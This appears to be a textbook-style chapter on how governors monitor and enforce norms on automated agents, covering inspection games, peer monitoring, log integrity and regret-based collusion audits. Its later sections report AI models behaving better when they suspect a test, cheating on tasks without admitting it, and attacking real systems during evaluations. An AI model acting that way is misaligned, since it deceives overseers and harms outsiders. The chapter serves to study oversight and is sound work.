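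All three parts must be things that the sensors record, and the forbidden state should be something the agent controls. Dell'Anna and colleagues point out that a highway operator who wants to prevent collisions cannot make this a norm for drivers, because a collision also depends on other drivers and the weather. Similarly, an exchange that wants to stop bluffing has to translate that aim into a rule about recorded actions. It could rule that a program which offers more than 10,000 shares for sale may not cancel the offer for five seconds. The exchange can always tell from its own records whether a program has complied. The rule will also catch some honest programs that cancel because of news, and it will miss a bluffer who waits six seconds.

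Often the sensors don't cover the whole norm. Alechina, Dastani and Logan call a monitor imperfect for a norm if it cannot observe enough to tell whether a trace complies. If the highway has sensors only in kilometres 2, 4 and 6, a car that speeds in kilometre 5 leaves the same record as one that doesn't. The operator can buy more sensors. *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments* (Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi) studies where to put monitors when each has a cost and the budget is limited. Alechina, Dastani and Logan suggest replacing the norm with an approximation that the existing sensors can decide perfectly. Here the speed limit could apply only in kilometres 2, 4 and 6, with no limit in the others.

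Some governors cannot change their norms to fit what they can observe. An online marketplace, for example, cannot rewrite trading law, as Criado and Such (2015) point out in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*. They propose deducing the missing actions from the visible ones.

### Working out actions that nobody saw

The example has three robots and six offices, *a* to *f*. No robot may move into an office that another robot occupies when the move begins. Robot 1 starts in *a*, robot 2 in *d* and robot 3 in *e*. Cameras cover only the corridors between *a* and *b*, *b* and *c*, and *b* and *f*.

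In the first round, robot 1 moves from *a* to *b*, and the other two move into *a* along corridors without cameras. The monitor sees only robot 1. In the second round, it sees robot 1 go from *b* to *c* and robot 3 go from *a* to *b*. It has not seen any robot break the rule, but it can reason as follows.

1. Robot 3 left *a* in the second round, so it was in *a* at the end of the first.
2. Robot 3 started in *e*, from which it could reach *a*, *d* or *f*. Only *a* fits, so it moved from *e* to *a*.
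3. Robot 1 was still in *a* when that move began. Robot 3 therefore broke the rule.
4. Robot 2 started in *d*, from which it could reach only *a* or *e*. The records don't show which it chose, but robot 1 occupied *a* and robot 3 occupied *e*. Robot 2 broke the rule either way.

Criado and Such call robot 3's violation "identified". They call robot 2's "discovered", because the monitor knows that robot 2 committed a violation but not which move it was. If the possible moves break norms of different importance, they suggest presuming that the agent broke the least important norm.

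Two methods automate this reasoning. The full method lists every combination of unseen moves that fits the records and accepts only the moves that appear in every combination. The number of combinations grows exponentially, so this method works only for small systems. The approximate method considers each unseen agent separately and eliminates the moves that the records rule out. Whenever only one move remains for an agent, the method adds that move to the records and repeats the process.

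Both methods aim to report only violations that must have occurred. When the monitor cannot tell, its verdict is "unknown", and a governor that counted unknowns as compliance would overstate its own success. The guarantee holds only if the monitor has a correct map, the robots' moves always succeed, and every robot moves in every round. If robots could stay where they were, robot 2 might have waited in *d* without breaking a rule, and the monitor would have to withdraw that finding but not the one against robot 3.

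Criado and Such tested the approximate method in simulated buildings with 3 to 500 offices and 2 to 250 robots. The table gives the percentage of violations that each monitor detected.

| Corridors with cameras | Direct observation only | Reconstruction: identified | Reconstruction: discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14% | 9% |
| 40% | 31% | 40% | 12% |
| 60% | 55% | 71% | 10% |
| 80% | 78% | 91% | 4% |

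With cameras in 40 per cent of corridors, approximate reconstruction raised detection of violations from 31 to 52 per cent. In small buildings, where the researchers could also run the full method, the approximate method performed about as well. The full method did better in a second set of simulations, which had several norms and actions that depended on one another. In the small systems in that set, at 40 per cent observation, direct observation detected 32 per cent of violations, the approximate method 45 per cent and the full method 56 per cent.

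Reconstruction helps much less when agents have more options. When a building had only as many corridors as offices, reconstruction identified 98 per cent of violations, compared with 51 per cent for direct observation. When corridors linked every pair of offices, it identified 49 per cent and discovered another 7 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for direct observation. A language-model agent that can send any message to anyone has far more options than the simulated robots, so the method should help less with such agents. The robots also moved at random. An agent that meant to break the rule would use the corridors without cameras, and the monitor would catch it less often than the rates in the table.

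### How often to inspect

A governor may be able to inspect any of the agents' behaviour but lack the resources to inspect all of it. Suppose the exchange can detect price manipulation only by having an analyst review a program's orders for the day. A program that manipulates prices gains 10, which it keeps even if caught, and is fined 100 if the analyst reviews its orders. An inspection costs the exchange 1, and catching a manipulator is worth 20 to it. Economists call this an inspection game. Each cell below gives the exchange's payoff, then the program's. The payoffs exclude the harm that manipulation does to the market, which occurs whether or not the exchange catches it.

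| | Program complies | Program violates |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange inspects | −1, 0 | 19, −90 |
| Exchange does not inspect | 0, 0 | 0, 10 |

No pair of fixed choices lasts. If the exchange always inspects, the program complies, the inspections become a waste of money and the exchange stops. The program then violates, and the exchange has reason to inspect again. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random. As with any fine, the program is indifferent when the chance of detection times the fine equals its gain, which here means an inspection rate of 10/100, or 10 per cent. If the program violates with probability *v*, an inspection brings the exchange

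20*v* − 1,

which is zero at *v* = 0.05. The exchange therefore inspects 10 per cent of the time, and violations settle at 5 per cent. They can't settle at zero, because the exchange would then have no reason to inspect. With 500 programs, the exchange carries out 50 inspections a day on average and catches 2.5 of the 25 violators. The inspections cost 50 and the catches are worth 50.

At equilibrium, raising the fine from 100 to 200 halves the inspection rate to 5 per cent but does not change the violation rate, which depends only on the exchange's own costs and benefits. If an inspection cost 0.5 instead of 1, violations would fall to 2.5 per cent. A higher fine does reduce violations when the exchange lacks the staff for the inspections it needs. If it can inspect only 6 per cent of programs and the fine is 100, a violation still gains a program 4 on average, so every program violates.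 A fine of 200 would prevent this because the exchange would need to inspect only 5 per cent of programs.

The calculation assumes that both sides know all the payoffs and care only about their average payoff, that programs cannot predict inspections, and that an inspection never gives a wrong answer. If an inspection missed a violation half the time, the exchange would have to inspect 20 per cent of the time and the violation rate would settle at 10 per cent.

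The standard inspection game also takes the value of a catch as given. Forschung Sachsen-Anhalt's *Optimal contracts for agents who play inspection games*, a description of a research project, criticises the model because it leaves the harm from a violation out of the monitor's payoffs and does not explain where the monitor's reward comes from. The project adds a third party who suffers the harm and receives the fine. An exchange is in that position if it employs analysts and can choose their bonus. Raising the bonus so that a catch is worth 40 to the analysts instead of 20 would halve violations, from 5 to 2.5 per cent.

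An exchange can do better still if it can commit to an inspection rate. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) discusses leadership, in which the inspector commits to an announced strategy. If the exchange commits to inspecting 11 per cent of the time, a violation brings an expected 10 − 11 = −1, so a program that believes the announcement never violates. The inspections then cost 0.11 per program per day and find nothing. Without the commitment, inspections pay for themselves but 5 per cent of programs do harm every day, so committing is worthwhile if each violation does more than 0.11/0.05 = 2.2 of harm. It is hard to keep paying for inspections that never find anything. A law that fixes the rate would help, as would a public lottery that picks the programs to inspect.

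### Agents that have to learn the inspection rate

If the governor doesn't announce its inspection rate, agents have to estimate it from experience. In *Norm Monitoring with Asymmetric Information*, Meneguzzi, Logan and Fagundes (2014) trained eleven simulated drivers, each under a different probability of detection for illegal parking, from 0 to 1, and then moved them all to a world where it was 0.5. Drivers that expected less detection incurred more fines than they expected, and so learned that their estimates were wrong. Drivers that expected more detection kept to the rules and received the reward they expected, so they had no reason to change. Meneguzzi and colleagues proposed that a governor could therefore save money by inspecting newcomers heavily and cutting back once their habits have formed, but they did not simulate a governor that does this.

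Li, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning of Normative Monitoring Intensities*, looked more closely at how agents learn. A driver crosses a small grid and can park legally for a reward of 20 or illegally for 50, with −100 instead if the governor detects it. If *p* is the probability of detection, the two are equally good when

50(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 20, or *p* = 0.2.

A driver that learned by SARSA, a standard reinforcement-learning method, switched to legal parking when the probability of detection reached about 0.22, after a million practice trips in each of ten runs. With Q-learning, another standard method, the driver valued the two parking places almost equally whenever that probability was below 0.15, and Li and colleagues could not explain why. Even in this simple setting, the effect of light inspection depended on the driver's learning algorithm, which a governor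 of black-box agents cannot see.

Li and colleagues also changed the detection probability from 0 to 1 partway through. Before the change, the SARSA driver's total reward per trip averaged about 110. It then dropped sharply, and after a few bad trips the driver switched to legal parking and averaged about 80. This suggests that agents may notice quickly when a governor becomes stricter. The experiment did not test whether they are slow to notice when it becomes more lenient, which the saving that Meneguzzi and colleagues had in mind depends on. A driver that always parks legally would never discover that enforcement had relaxed, but these drivers took a random action a tenth of the time, and an owner with a thousand copies of one agent can compare their experiences. Neither study has a governor that learns, and Li and colleagues leave the best schedule of inspections to future work.

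### Paying agents to watch one another

In all these schemes, the governor provides the resources for monitoring. *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018) presents a scheme in which the agents do the monitoring themselves in return for tokens. Its example is a website where agents post content and the rules forbid, for instance, copyrighted images.

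Submitting a post costs one token. The website asks for volunteers to check the post and picks one at random. The checker earns a reward only for finding a violation, in which case the website discards the post. If a share *b* of submissions break the rules, the reward is 1/*b* tokens. With *b* = 0.2, the checker earns five tokens one time in five, or an average of one token per check, which equals the cost of submitting a post.

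The submitter pays a randomly chosen agent, and another randomly chosen agent with enough tokens pays the reward. The website never handles the tokens, so the total stays constant. If the website paid the rewards, a run of successful checks would leave most agents with plenty of tokens and no reason to volunteer, while a run of failures would leave many unable to post.

Tokens are useful only for posting, so each agent volunteers to check posts when it has fewer tokens than some threshold. Alechina and colleagues prove that, if the agents are numerous and patient enough, there is a threshold at which none of them can gain more than a negligible amount by acting differently. A volunteer is then always available. If violations are accidental, volunteers check every post and catch every violation. The same rules also allow an equilibrium in which nobody checks and everybody posts freely, so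 the website has to tell agents which equilibrium to play.

The result changes when violations are deliberate. Suppose an agent gets 1 from a permitted post and *κ*, which is more than 1, from a forbidden one. Alechina and colleagues prove that no equilibrium then has perfect enforcement. If one did, the checkers would catch every forbidden post, so nobody would submit any. Checking takes effort and is rewarded only when it finds a violation, so nobody would check. But then any agent could gain by submitting a forbidden post, so this could not be an equilibrium. Requiring volunteers to check does not help. The preprint, *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016), notes that a volunteer who knows there is nothing to find would report finding nothing without checking.

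The proof assumes that checkers choose for themselves whether to check and earn nothing from a clean post, so it doesn't apply to an exchange that has committed to inspecting 11 per cent of programs. A website could also plant forbidden posts so that checkers always had something to find, but the planted posts would have to be convincing.

Alechina and colleagues instead let the website choose a small rate of violations that it can tolerate. The website decides whether to have volunteers check a post only after the agent has submitted it, and has it checked with probability 1 − 1/*κ*. A forbidden post, which is worth *κ* times as much as a permitted one, then gets through with probability 1/*κ*, so the two are worth the same on average. The website has to have half of all posts checked if a forbidden post is worth twice as much as a permitted one, and 90 per cent if it is worth ten times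 as much. These rates are far above the 10 per cent in the inspection game because an offender loses only the post and pays no fine.

Agents that are indifferent could violate at any rate, so the website steers them. It sets a target *β*\* and the reward at 1/*β*\*, tracks the actual rate *β*, and has posts checked with probability

1 − *β*\*/(*βκ*).

With a target of 1 per cent and *κ* = 2, the scheme checks half of all posts when violations are on target and three-quarters when they reach 2 per cent. If violations fall below the target, it checks fewer posts and so encourages more violations, because checkers need some to find, an effect that Alechina and colleagues themselves call perverse.

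The formula also requires the website to know *κ*, which a governor of black-box agents has to guess. If the website assumes *κ* is 2 when it is actually 4, agents are indifferent only when volunteers check three-quarters of posts, so violations settle at 2 per cent instead of 1, though the feedback still prevents a collapse.

The proofs hold for very large populations, so Alechina and colleagues ran simulations to find out how large a population needs to be. They gave the agents two tokens each on average and programmed them to volunteer when they held fewer than five. With 1,000 agents, the distribution of tokens stayed very close to the theoretical one over a million rounds. With 100 agents, the largest deviation was about ten times greater, which they thought might be tolerable. Even when every agent started with either no tokens or nine, the distribution settled after about five rounds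 per agent. The simulations show that the supply of volunteers is stable if agents follow the threshold rule, but they don't test whether real agents would follow it.

The scheme covers only norms that forbid a single action or state, so it could not enforce the speed limit between kilometres 2 and 7. It also requires violations that a checker is sure to recognise and can easily prove to others. Checkers may also collude by approving each other's forbidden posts. If 51 of 1,000 agents collude, a forbidden post from one of them has about a 5 per cent chance of being checked by another. If three checkers must all approve, the chance that all three are colluders is about 0.01 per cent. Alechina and colleagues expect three checkers to be enough in practice. The calculation assumes that the other 949 agents are independent, but the operator of a website that cannot identify agents' owners doesn't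 know whether they are.

### Identities and logs

The token scheme deters agents from leaving and returning under another name, because newcomers start without tokens and so get no free posts. Fines and conditional norms have no such protection. Suppose the exchange limits each program to 100 orders a second, and lowers the limit to 50 until the market closes for any program it has warned. The owner of a warned program can stop it and start a copy under a new name. The copy's trace contains no warning, so the monitor treats 90 orders a second as compliant. Even an owner who has not been warned can evade the general limit by splitting 150 orders a second between two programs. The exchange can close both gaps by keeping one trace per owner, provided it knows who owns each program.

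Reid and colleagues classify identity and logging as "foundational" controls, meaning that other controls depend on them, and want an identifiable party to answer for every agent. This is harder with language-model agents than with trading programs, because one design can run as many separate instances, each with its own context, and an agent may be able to start other agents. Reid and colleagues recommend that a new agent generally receive only some of its parent's permissions, and that somebody govern it for as long as it exists. To check this afterwards, a governor needs a log of which agent started which and on whose authority, along with the time, the action and its result.

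A single organisation can impose such a log on all its agents, but it has to decide what to record. Reid and colleagues observe that office agents working for different employees may interact through shared documents, calendars and code, often without anyone planning it. A log of messages between agents would miss these interactions.

When a task passes between agents of different organisations, no single log contains the whole trace. Suppose a retailer's agent orders goods from a supplier's agent, which books transport through a carrier's agent, and the customer's address ends up with an advertiser. Each company has a record of only its own part, so finding out who passed the address on means joining the three logs. That requires a common order number, clocks that agree and three companies willing to share. Companies that join a platform under common rules can agree to all this in advance,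 including a shared registry of agents. On the open internet nobody can require it, and in August 2026 Reid and colleagues still listed agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure. Even with complete logs, it may be unclear who is responsible, because agents can produce more records than people can read, their messages to each other may drift into forms people no longer understand, and some failures come from the interaction of agents that each behaved acceptably.

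Owners can also edit the logs they supply to the governor. Avenhaus and colleagues treat this as a separate game, in which the inspected party may falsify data to hide illegal actions. The governor should therefore prefer records it makes itself, as the exchange does with orders. Where it can't, it can compare the logs of both sides to a transaction. If the supplier deletes the message in which it received the customer's address, the retailer's log will still contain it, unless the two have agreed to delete it from both logs.

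## Inferring compliance from the records

A complete log shows whether a program sent 101 orders in a second, but not whether two sellers are colluding. Suppose two shops in an online marketplace leave pricing to software, and both charge 6 for a similar lamp. Each may have arrived at 6 independently, or each may be keeping its price up because the other does, and the price alone doesn't show which. To enforce a norm such as "do not collude", a governor has to infer compliance from many actions taken together.

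To decide whether human sellers have colluded, American courts look for an express agreement. That doesn't work for pricing algorithms, because in simulations some have learned to keep prices high without exchanging messages or being programmed to do so. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose auditing the seller's data instead. Reading the algorithm's source code has the drawbacks described earlier. They argue that running the algorithm on test inputs is also inadequate, because no regulator can try every input and a seller can hide the collusive behaviour from the test, as Volkswagen did with its cars' emissions.

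### Calibrated regret

The audit measures a seller's *calibrated regret*: how much more it would have earned per round by replacing each price it posted with another, every time it posted it. Let *p*ₜ be the price posted in round *t*, *c* the seller's cost per item, and *x*ₜ(*q*) the quantity it would have sold in that round at price *q*. Over *T* rounds, the regret is

*R*(*c*) = max over *σ* of (1/*T*) Σₜ [(*σ*(*p*ₜ) − *c*) · *x*ₜ(*σ*(*p*ₜ)) − (*p*ₜ − *c*) · *x*ₜ(*p*ₜ)].

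Here *σ* is a replacement rule, such as "5 wherever the seller posted 6". The competitors' prices stay as they were.

Suppose a seller with a cost of 2 meets one buyer in each of 100 rounds. It posts a price of 6 in 60 rounds and 4 in the other 40. The table gives the number of lamps it would have sold at each price, with the profit in brackets.

| Price posted | Rounds | At a price of 4 | At a price of 5 | At a price of 6 |
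|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60 | 45 (90) | 40 (120) | 24 (96) |
| 4 | 40 | 30 (60) | 10 (30) | 5 (20) |

The seller earned 96 + 60 = 156. It would have earned 24 more by posting 5 every time it posted 6. In the rounds where it posted 4, no other price would have earned more. Its calibrated regret is therefore 24/100, or 0.24 per round.

A simpler measure, best-in-hindsight regret, compares the seller's profit with that of the best single price for all rounds. Always charging 4 or always charging 5 would have earned 150, less than the seller's 156, so the seller appears to have no regret. It evidently knows which buyers are looking for a bargain, and the profit from that knowledge hides its failure to compete for the others. In a similar example from Hartline and colleagues, a seller with a cost of 0.1 charges bargain hunters 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its competitor. Charging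 the second group 0.60 instead would raise its profit from them by about 8 per cent.

The simpler measure also fails when nobody has private information. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) proved in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* that a seller can manipulate a competitor that uses one of several common learning methods into charging high prices, while both sellers' best-in-hindsight regret approaches zero.

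A seller is considered non-collusive if its calibrated regret is low, because a colluding seller gives up profit it could have earned immediately. In the table, the seller could have taken customers from its competitor by charging 5. A seller with almost no regret is already doing the best it can against the others' prices, which is what economists mean by competing. Any seller can meet this standard whatever the others do, because known algorithms achieve regret that approaches zero in any market. The standard also allows prices to move together for innocent reasons. For example, hotels in a business district may all charge more on weekdays because they know demand is higher then.

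### Estimating sales at other prices

The regulator doesn't have most of the numbers in the table. In a round where the seller posted 6, the records contain the sales at 6 but not what would have happened at 5.

The 2024 test avoids this problem by requiring sellers to randomise their prices. Suppose the software posts a price of 5 with probability 0.1 in every round. The auditor counts each sale at 5 as ten sales and counts zero for every round when the software posts another price. Over many rounds, the average approaches the average sales per round at a price of 5. The method can't estimate sales at a price that has no chance of being posted, so the seller must give every permitted price some chance in every round. The seller must also log those chances, the price drawn and the resulting sales.

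A seller can adapt an existing algorithm by sometimes overriding it with a random price. With ten permitted prices, doing this in 10 per cent of rounds gives each price at least a 1 per cent chance of being chosen. If the highest price is 1, this adds at most 0.1 to the seller's regret.

Estimates based on rare prices are noisy, so the test adds a margin for error. A seller passes only if its estimated regret plus the margin is no more than twice the target. For the ten-price seller, with a target of 0.1 and a 5 per cent error rate, the formula guarantees a reliable verdict after about 1.7 billion rounds. Even with an estimated regret of zero, the seller would need about 420 million rounds to pass, or 13 years at one price a second. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the test requires a large number of rounds and recommend it for online markets with very frequent transactions.

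Some sellers also have good reasons never to post certain prices. A shop may charge 2.99 but never 3.00, or avoid the number 13. The 2025 version allows for this by using *pessimistic* regret, the highest regret consistent with the records. It works in four steps.

1. The auditor estimates sales at the prices that the seller might have posted, as before. For any other price, it assumes the seller would have sold as much as at the next lower price it does use. Sales can't be higher than that if buyers never buy more when the price rises. If there is no lower price, the auditor assumes that everyone would have bought.
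2. For each price posted, the auditor finds the most profitable replacement, and then adds up the gains.
3. It repeats the calculation for every cost that the seller might plausibly have, and keeps the lowest total.
4. It adds the margin for error and compares the result with twice the target.

This has little effect on the shop that charges 2.99, because the auditor assumes it would have sold just as much at 3.00, which adds only a cent per sale. A wide gap between prices has a larger effect. If the lamp seller never posts 5, the auditor assumes 45 sales at that price instead of 40 in the first group of rounds, and 30 instead of 10 in the second. The seller's calculated regret rises from 0.24 to 0.69, and much of the increase comes from rounds in which 4 really was the best price.

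Hartline and colleagues accept this because they think the seller should have to produce the evidence. They also prove that a more lenient test could not reliably fail sellers with persistent regret.

### What if the regulator doesn't know the cost?

The third step uses whichever plausible cost gives the seller the lowest regret. If the lamp seller's cost were 3 instead of 2, its regret would be only 0.08. At a cost of 3.5 it would be zero, because 6 and 4 would then have been the right prices to charge. A regulator who knows that the cost is between 1.5 and 2.5 will calculate a regret of at least 0.16. One who considers anything up to 3.5 plausible has to treat the seller as competitive.

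The 2025 paper tested how much this matters by running 100 simulations in which two sellers, with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, used Q-learning to set prices for a million rounds. In the most profitable competitive equilibrium, the sellers would charge 0.50 and 0.55. In most runs they ended up charging 0.60 and 0.65, which raised their profits by 6 to 7 per cent.

The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1 and about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. Under the researchers' illustrative threshold of 0.006, a regulator who knew the cost would fail the seller, but one who allowed for costs up to 0.3 would pass it. A regulator who knows little about costs may therefore miss prices above the competitive level. The algorithm had not been given a false cost, and better sales data would not have solved the problem, since the same pattern appeared when the researchers calculated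 regret from the true demand.

This comparison leaves out the margin for error. The sellers had 19 possible prices and chose one at random in 1 per cent of rounds, so the rarest prices came up about once in 1,900 rounds. The margin after a million rounds would be more than 100 times the highest price under the paper's formula. These sellers would have failed the full test, and so would any honest seller that chose random prices as rarely. The experiment is better evidence about the effect of unknown costs than about how the complete audit would perform.

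Hartline and colleagues suggest that the regulator should investigate what costs are reasonable in the market. Companies that supply pricing software could also log the cost that each seller enters. A seller might still enter a false cost, but the regulator could then compare the logged figure with the seller's invoices.

### Does the audit catch the right conduct?

A seller can fail the audit because it is bad at pricing. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, concedes that nobody can distinguish a seller that strategically leads prices upward from an ignorant one that posts a high price. Hartline and colleagues reply that good algorithms are readily available, so a profit-seeking firm has no sensible reason to use a bad one. That is a reasonable argument for making the audit a condition of using pricing software, but a failed audit still doesn't prove collusion.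 A governor that adopts the test would do better to write the norm as "keep calibrated regret below this level", because it can check that.

The audit's treatment of competitors' reactions is more controversial. The lamp seller gains 24 by cutting its price from 6 to 5 only if its competitor keeps its own price unchanged. If the seller expects a price war, staying at 6 may be in its long-term interest, but it still fails the audit. Hartline and colleagues intend this because they regard high prices sustained by the threat of punishment as collusion. American law generally doesn't, unless there is an agreement. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, asked in 1988 how a court could order a firm to set prices without considering how its competitors would react. The audit is a workable answer for algorithms, but it imposes a stricter duty than existing law, and a legislature would have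 to decide whether to adopt that duty.

Auditing one seller is not enough. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies markets in which one seller commits to a low-regret algorithm and a second then chooses its own pricing in response. It proves that prices rise well above the competitive level and that both sellers benefit. The second seller doesn't need to threaten anyone, and can even draw its prices from a fixed distribution without looking at the first seller's. An audit of the first seller would find nothing wrong. The regulator would have to audit the second seller as well to detect its high regret.

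Other methods look at outcomes, such as how far sellers have divided a market between them, or require more access. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, point out that a price record is a single path through an algorithm's possible behaviour. If nobody cut prices during the period, the record doesn't show how the algorithms would have responded to a cut. They propose that an auditor query frozen copies of two sellers' algorithms for their next prices after every possible pair of previous prices, and map the results.

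In a competitive market, most paths on this map lead straight back to the usual prices. If the algorithms punish price cuts, many paths first pass through the same low-price state. Eschenbaum and Meylahn measured this bottleneck in 1,800 simulated pairs of Q-learning sellers, each choosing among 15 prices. Pairs with larger bottlenecks tended to earn profits further above the competitive level (a correlation of 0.67). In the most collusive pairs trained to value future profits highly, the return paths from 223 of the 224 states outside the usual one typically passed through a single state.

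Unlike the regret audit, this method doesn't need the sellers' costs. However, it can miss algorithms that respond to a price cut by never returning to high prices, and a bottleneck may reflect an arbitrary response to a situation that rarely arose in training. Eschenbaum and Meylahn therefore recommend it for deciding where to look more closely, and do not treat a positive result as a finding of collusion. The owner also has to supply the copy, and the regulator has to verify that it matches the algorithm in use.

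### When most findings are wrong

Suppose a governor oversees 1,000 agents, 2 per cent of which are violating a norm. Its monitor flags 90 per cent of violators and 5 per cent of compliant agents.

| | Violating | Complying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The monitor classifies 95 per cent of the agents correctly, but only 18 of its 67 findings, or 27 per cent, are correct. Compliant agents so outnumber violators that even a low false-alarm rate produces more false findings than true ones. A finding also becomes less likely to be correct as compliance improves. If enforcement reduces the number of violators from 20 to 2, the monitor will flag about 2 violators and 50 compliant agents.

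In real searches, flagged cases can outnumber violations by far more. In 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, searched its transcripts for cases like the four in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during tests. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts. A second review of these found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The first scan was only a filter, since using the internet is not an offence. A governor that treated every flagged transcript as a violation would have been wrong more than two million times for each time it was right.

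The governor also needs to know the monitor's error rates to estimate how common violations are. If the monitor flags 6.7 per cent of agents and its false-alarm rate is 5 per cent, about 2 per cent are violating, but if the false-alarm rate is really 6.7 per cent, there may be no violators. The governor can measure the error rates by running test agents that it knows to be compliant or in violation.

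A finding of this quality can still support a modest fine. By the earlier formula, a fine of 200/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 235, is enough to deter a violation that gains 200, however few violators there are. But 49 of the 67 agents that pay it will be innocent. Although they may accept this if the fine is small and they can appeal, expelling them from the market would be much harder to defend.

For anything serious, the governor should treat the finding as a reason to investigate. If a second check were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first, about 16 violators and 2 or 3 compliant agents would fail both, so 87 per cent of the remaining findings would be correct. Repeating the same test doesn't achieve this, because a seller that fails the regret audit in March due to unusually high costs will probably fail again in April. The second check should use different evidence,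 such as invoices, the other party's logs or the owner's explanation.

While it investigates, the governor can take easily reversed steps, such as lowering a program's order limit. An exchange that fears a crash may reasonably suspend all 67 programs for an hour, as long as it does not claim that all 67 broke the rules.

### Does watched behaviour predict unwatched behaviour?

Even a correct finding covers only the behaviour that produced the records. Hartline and colleagues illustrate this with a seller that secretly flips a coin to choose between a collusive algorithm and a competitive one. If the coin selects the competitive one, the seller passes. They prove that no test based on the records alone can reliably estimate such an algorithm's average regret over both outcomes. They consider it enough to judge what the seller did. A governor that uses past behaviour to decide whether to admit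 an agent, or how closely to watch it, has to assume that the agent will keep behaving the same way.

The assumption is particularly doubtful if the agent can tell when it is being watched. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted without permission against real people and organisations (*Incident Report*). In an investigation published that October, AISI replayed the scenario with other models. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested.

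The newer models may be better behaved, or they may behave better when they suspect a test. Suppose a model breaks a rule 1 per cent of the time when it recognises a test and 10 per cent of the time otherwise. If it recognises a fifth of tests, the tester measures a violation rate of 8.2 per cent. If a later model breaks the rule at the same rates but recognises four-fifths of tests, the measured rate falls to 2.8 per cent. Both models still break the rule 10 per cent of the time in real use, provided they never mistake it for a test. A tester that only counts violations can't rule out this possibility.

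Newer models don't always talk more about being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found that a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 suggested unprompted that it was being tested less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. But both models could distinguish tests from real use, so silence is weak evidence that a model hasn't noticed a test. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

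A governor often cannot read the reasoning that a language model writes out while it works, because only the agent's owner has it. This text is also an incomplete guide to whether the agent complied. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating on tasks had tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. Written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide to what the most advanced models are doing, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

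It is safer if agents can't tell which of their actions will be inspected. An exchange can record every order and choose which trading programs to inspect only after the market has closed. A program then can't behave well only on the days it is inspected, because the choice is made after it has finished trading. A governor that has to test agents before admitting them can compare the test results with their later records, and distrust the test if the two differ. Neither precaution helps with conduct outside the governor's records, such as private messages in which two sellers' agents agree on the prices they then post on the marketplace.

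## Learning by trial and error which actions to forbid

An exchange's records show both whether traders obey its rules and whether those rules work. If the exchange has banned very large sell orders and prices still move by more than 5 per cent in a minute, it has probably banned the wrong thing. It could then keep trying different bans and retain those that work. In 2022, Oesterle and colleagues automated this process for a governor that can forbid actions but has no information about the agents beyond what they do.

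### The governed multi-agent system

The model has nine components (*I*, *S*, *O*, *σ*, *A*, *r*, *δ*, *π*ᴳ, *r*ᴳ). The first seven form a standard model of agents that each see part of a shared situation, and the last two add the governor.

| Symbol | Component | On the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| *I* | The agents | The trading programs |
| *S* | The possible states of the system | Prices and all outstanding orders |
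| *O* | The possible observations | What one program might see |
| *σ* | The observation functions, which turn a state into each agent's observation | The data feeds |
| *A* | The actions | The kinds of order |
| *r* | The agents' reward functions | The traders' profits |
| *δ* | The transition function, which gives the probability of each next state | The matching of orders |
| *π*ᴳ | The governor's policy | The rule for which orders to accept |
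| *r*ᴳ | The governor's reward function, with values from 0 to 1 | 1 if prices stay within bounds, otherwise 0 |

The agents' rewards are part of the model, but the governor never sees them. Its policy is a function

*π*ᴳ: *S* × *O* → 2^*A*,

where 2^*A* is the collection of all subsets of *A*. For each state and observation, the policy returns the set of actions that the agent may take, which must contain at least one action. With ten kinds of order there are 1,023 such sets.

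Each time step runs as follows.

1. Each agent *i* observes its part of the current state, *σ*ᵢ(*s*).
2. The governor applies its policy to the state and that observation, and gives the agent its allowed set, *A*ᵢ.
3. The agent picks an action from *A*ᵢ by its own method, which the governor doesn't know.
4. The environment carries out all the actions together, pays the rewards and moves to a new state.
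5. The governor adjusts its policy in the light of its own reward. The agents may adjust theirs too.

The governor changes its policy only between steps, so two agents that observe the same thing at the same moment always have the same options. Oesterle and colleagues consider this fair.

The degree of restriction for agent *i* is

*ρ*ᵢ = 1 − |*A*ᵢ| / |*A*|,

and the figure for the whole system is the average over all agents. With ten actions the maximum is 0.9, because every agent keeps at least one. The formula counts actions without weighing them, so banning an order that nobody uses raises the degree of restriction as much as banning one that everybody relies on.

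### A learner in an environment of learners

The governor is itself a reinforcement learner, whose actions are the allowed sets it hands out. From its point of view the agents are part of the environment, because its restrictions affect the next state only through the agents' choices:

*δ*′(*s*, allowed sets) = *δ*(*s*, the agents' choices from those sets).

The governor doesn't know *δ*′, but it doesn't need to. Many standard algorithms learn from results alone, without a model of what produces them.

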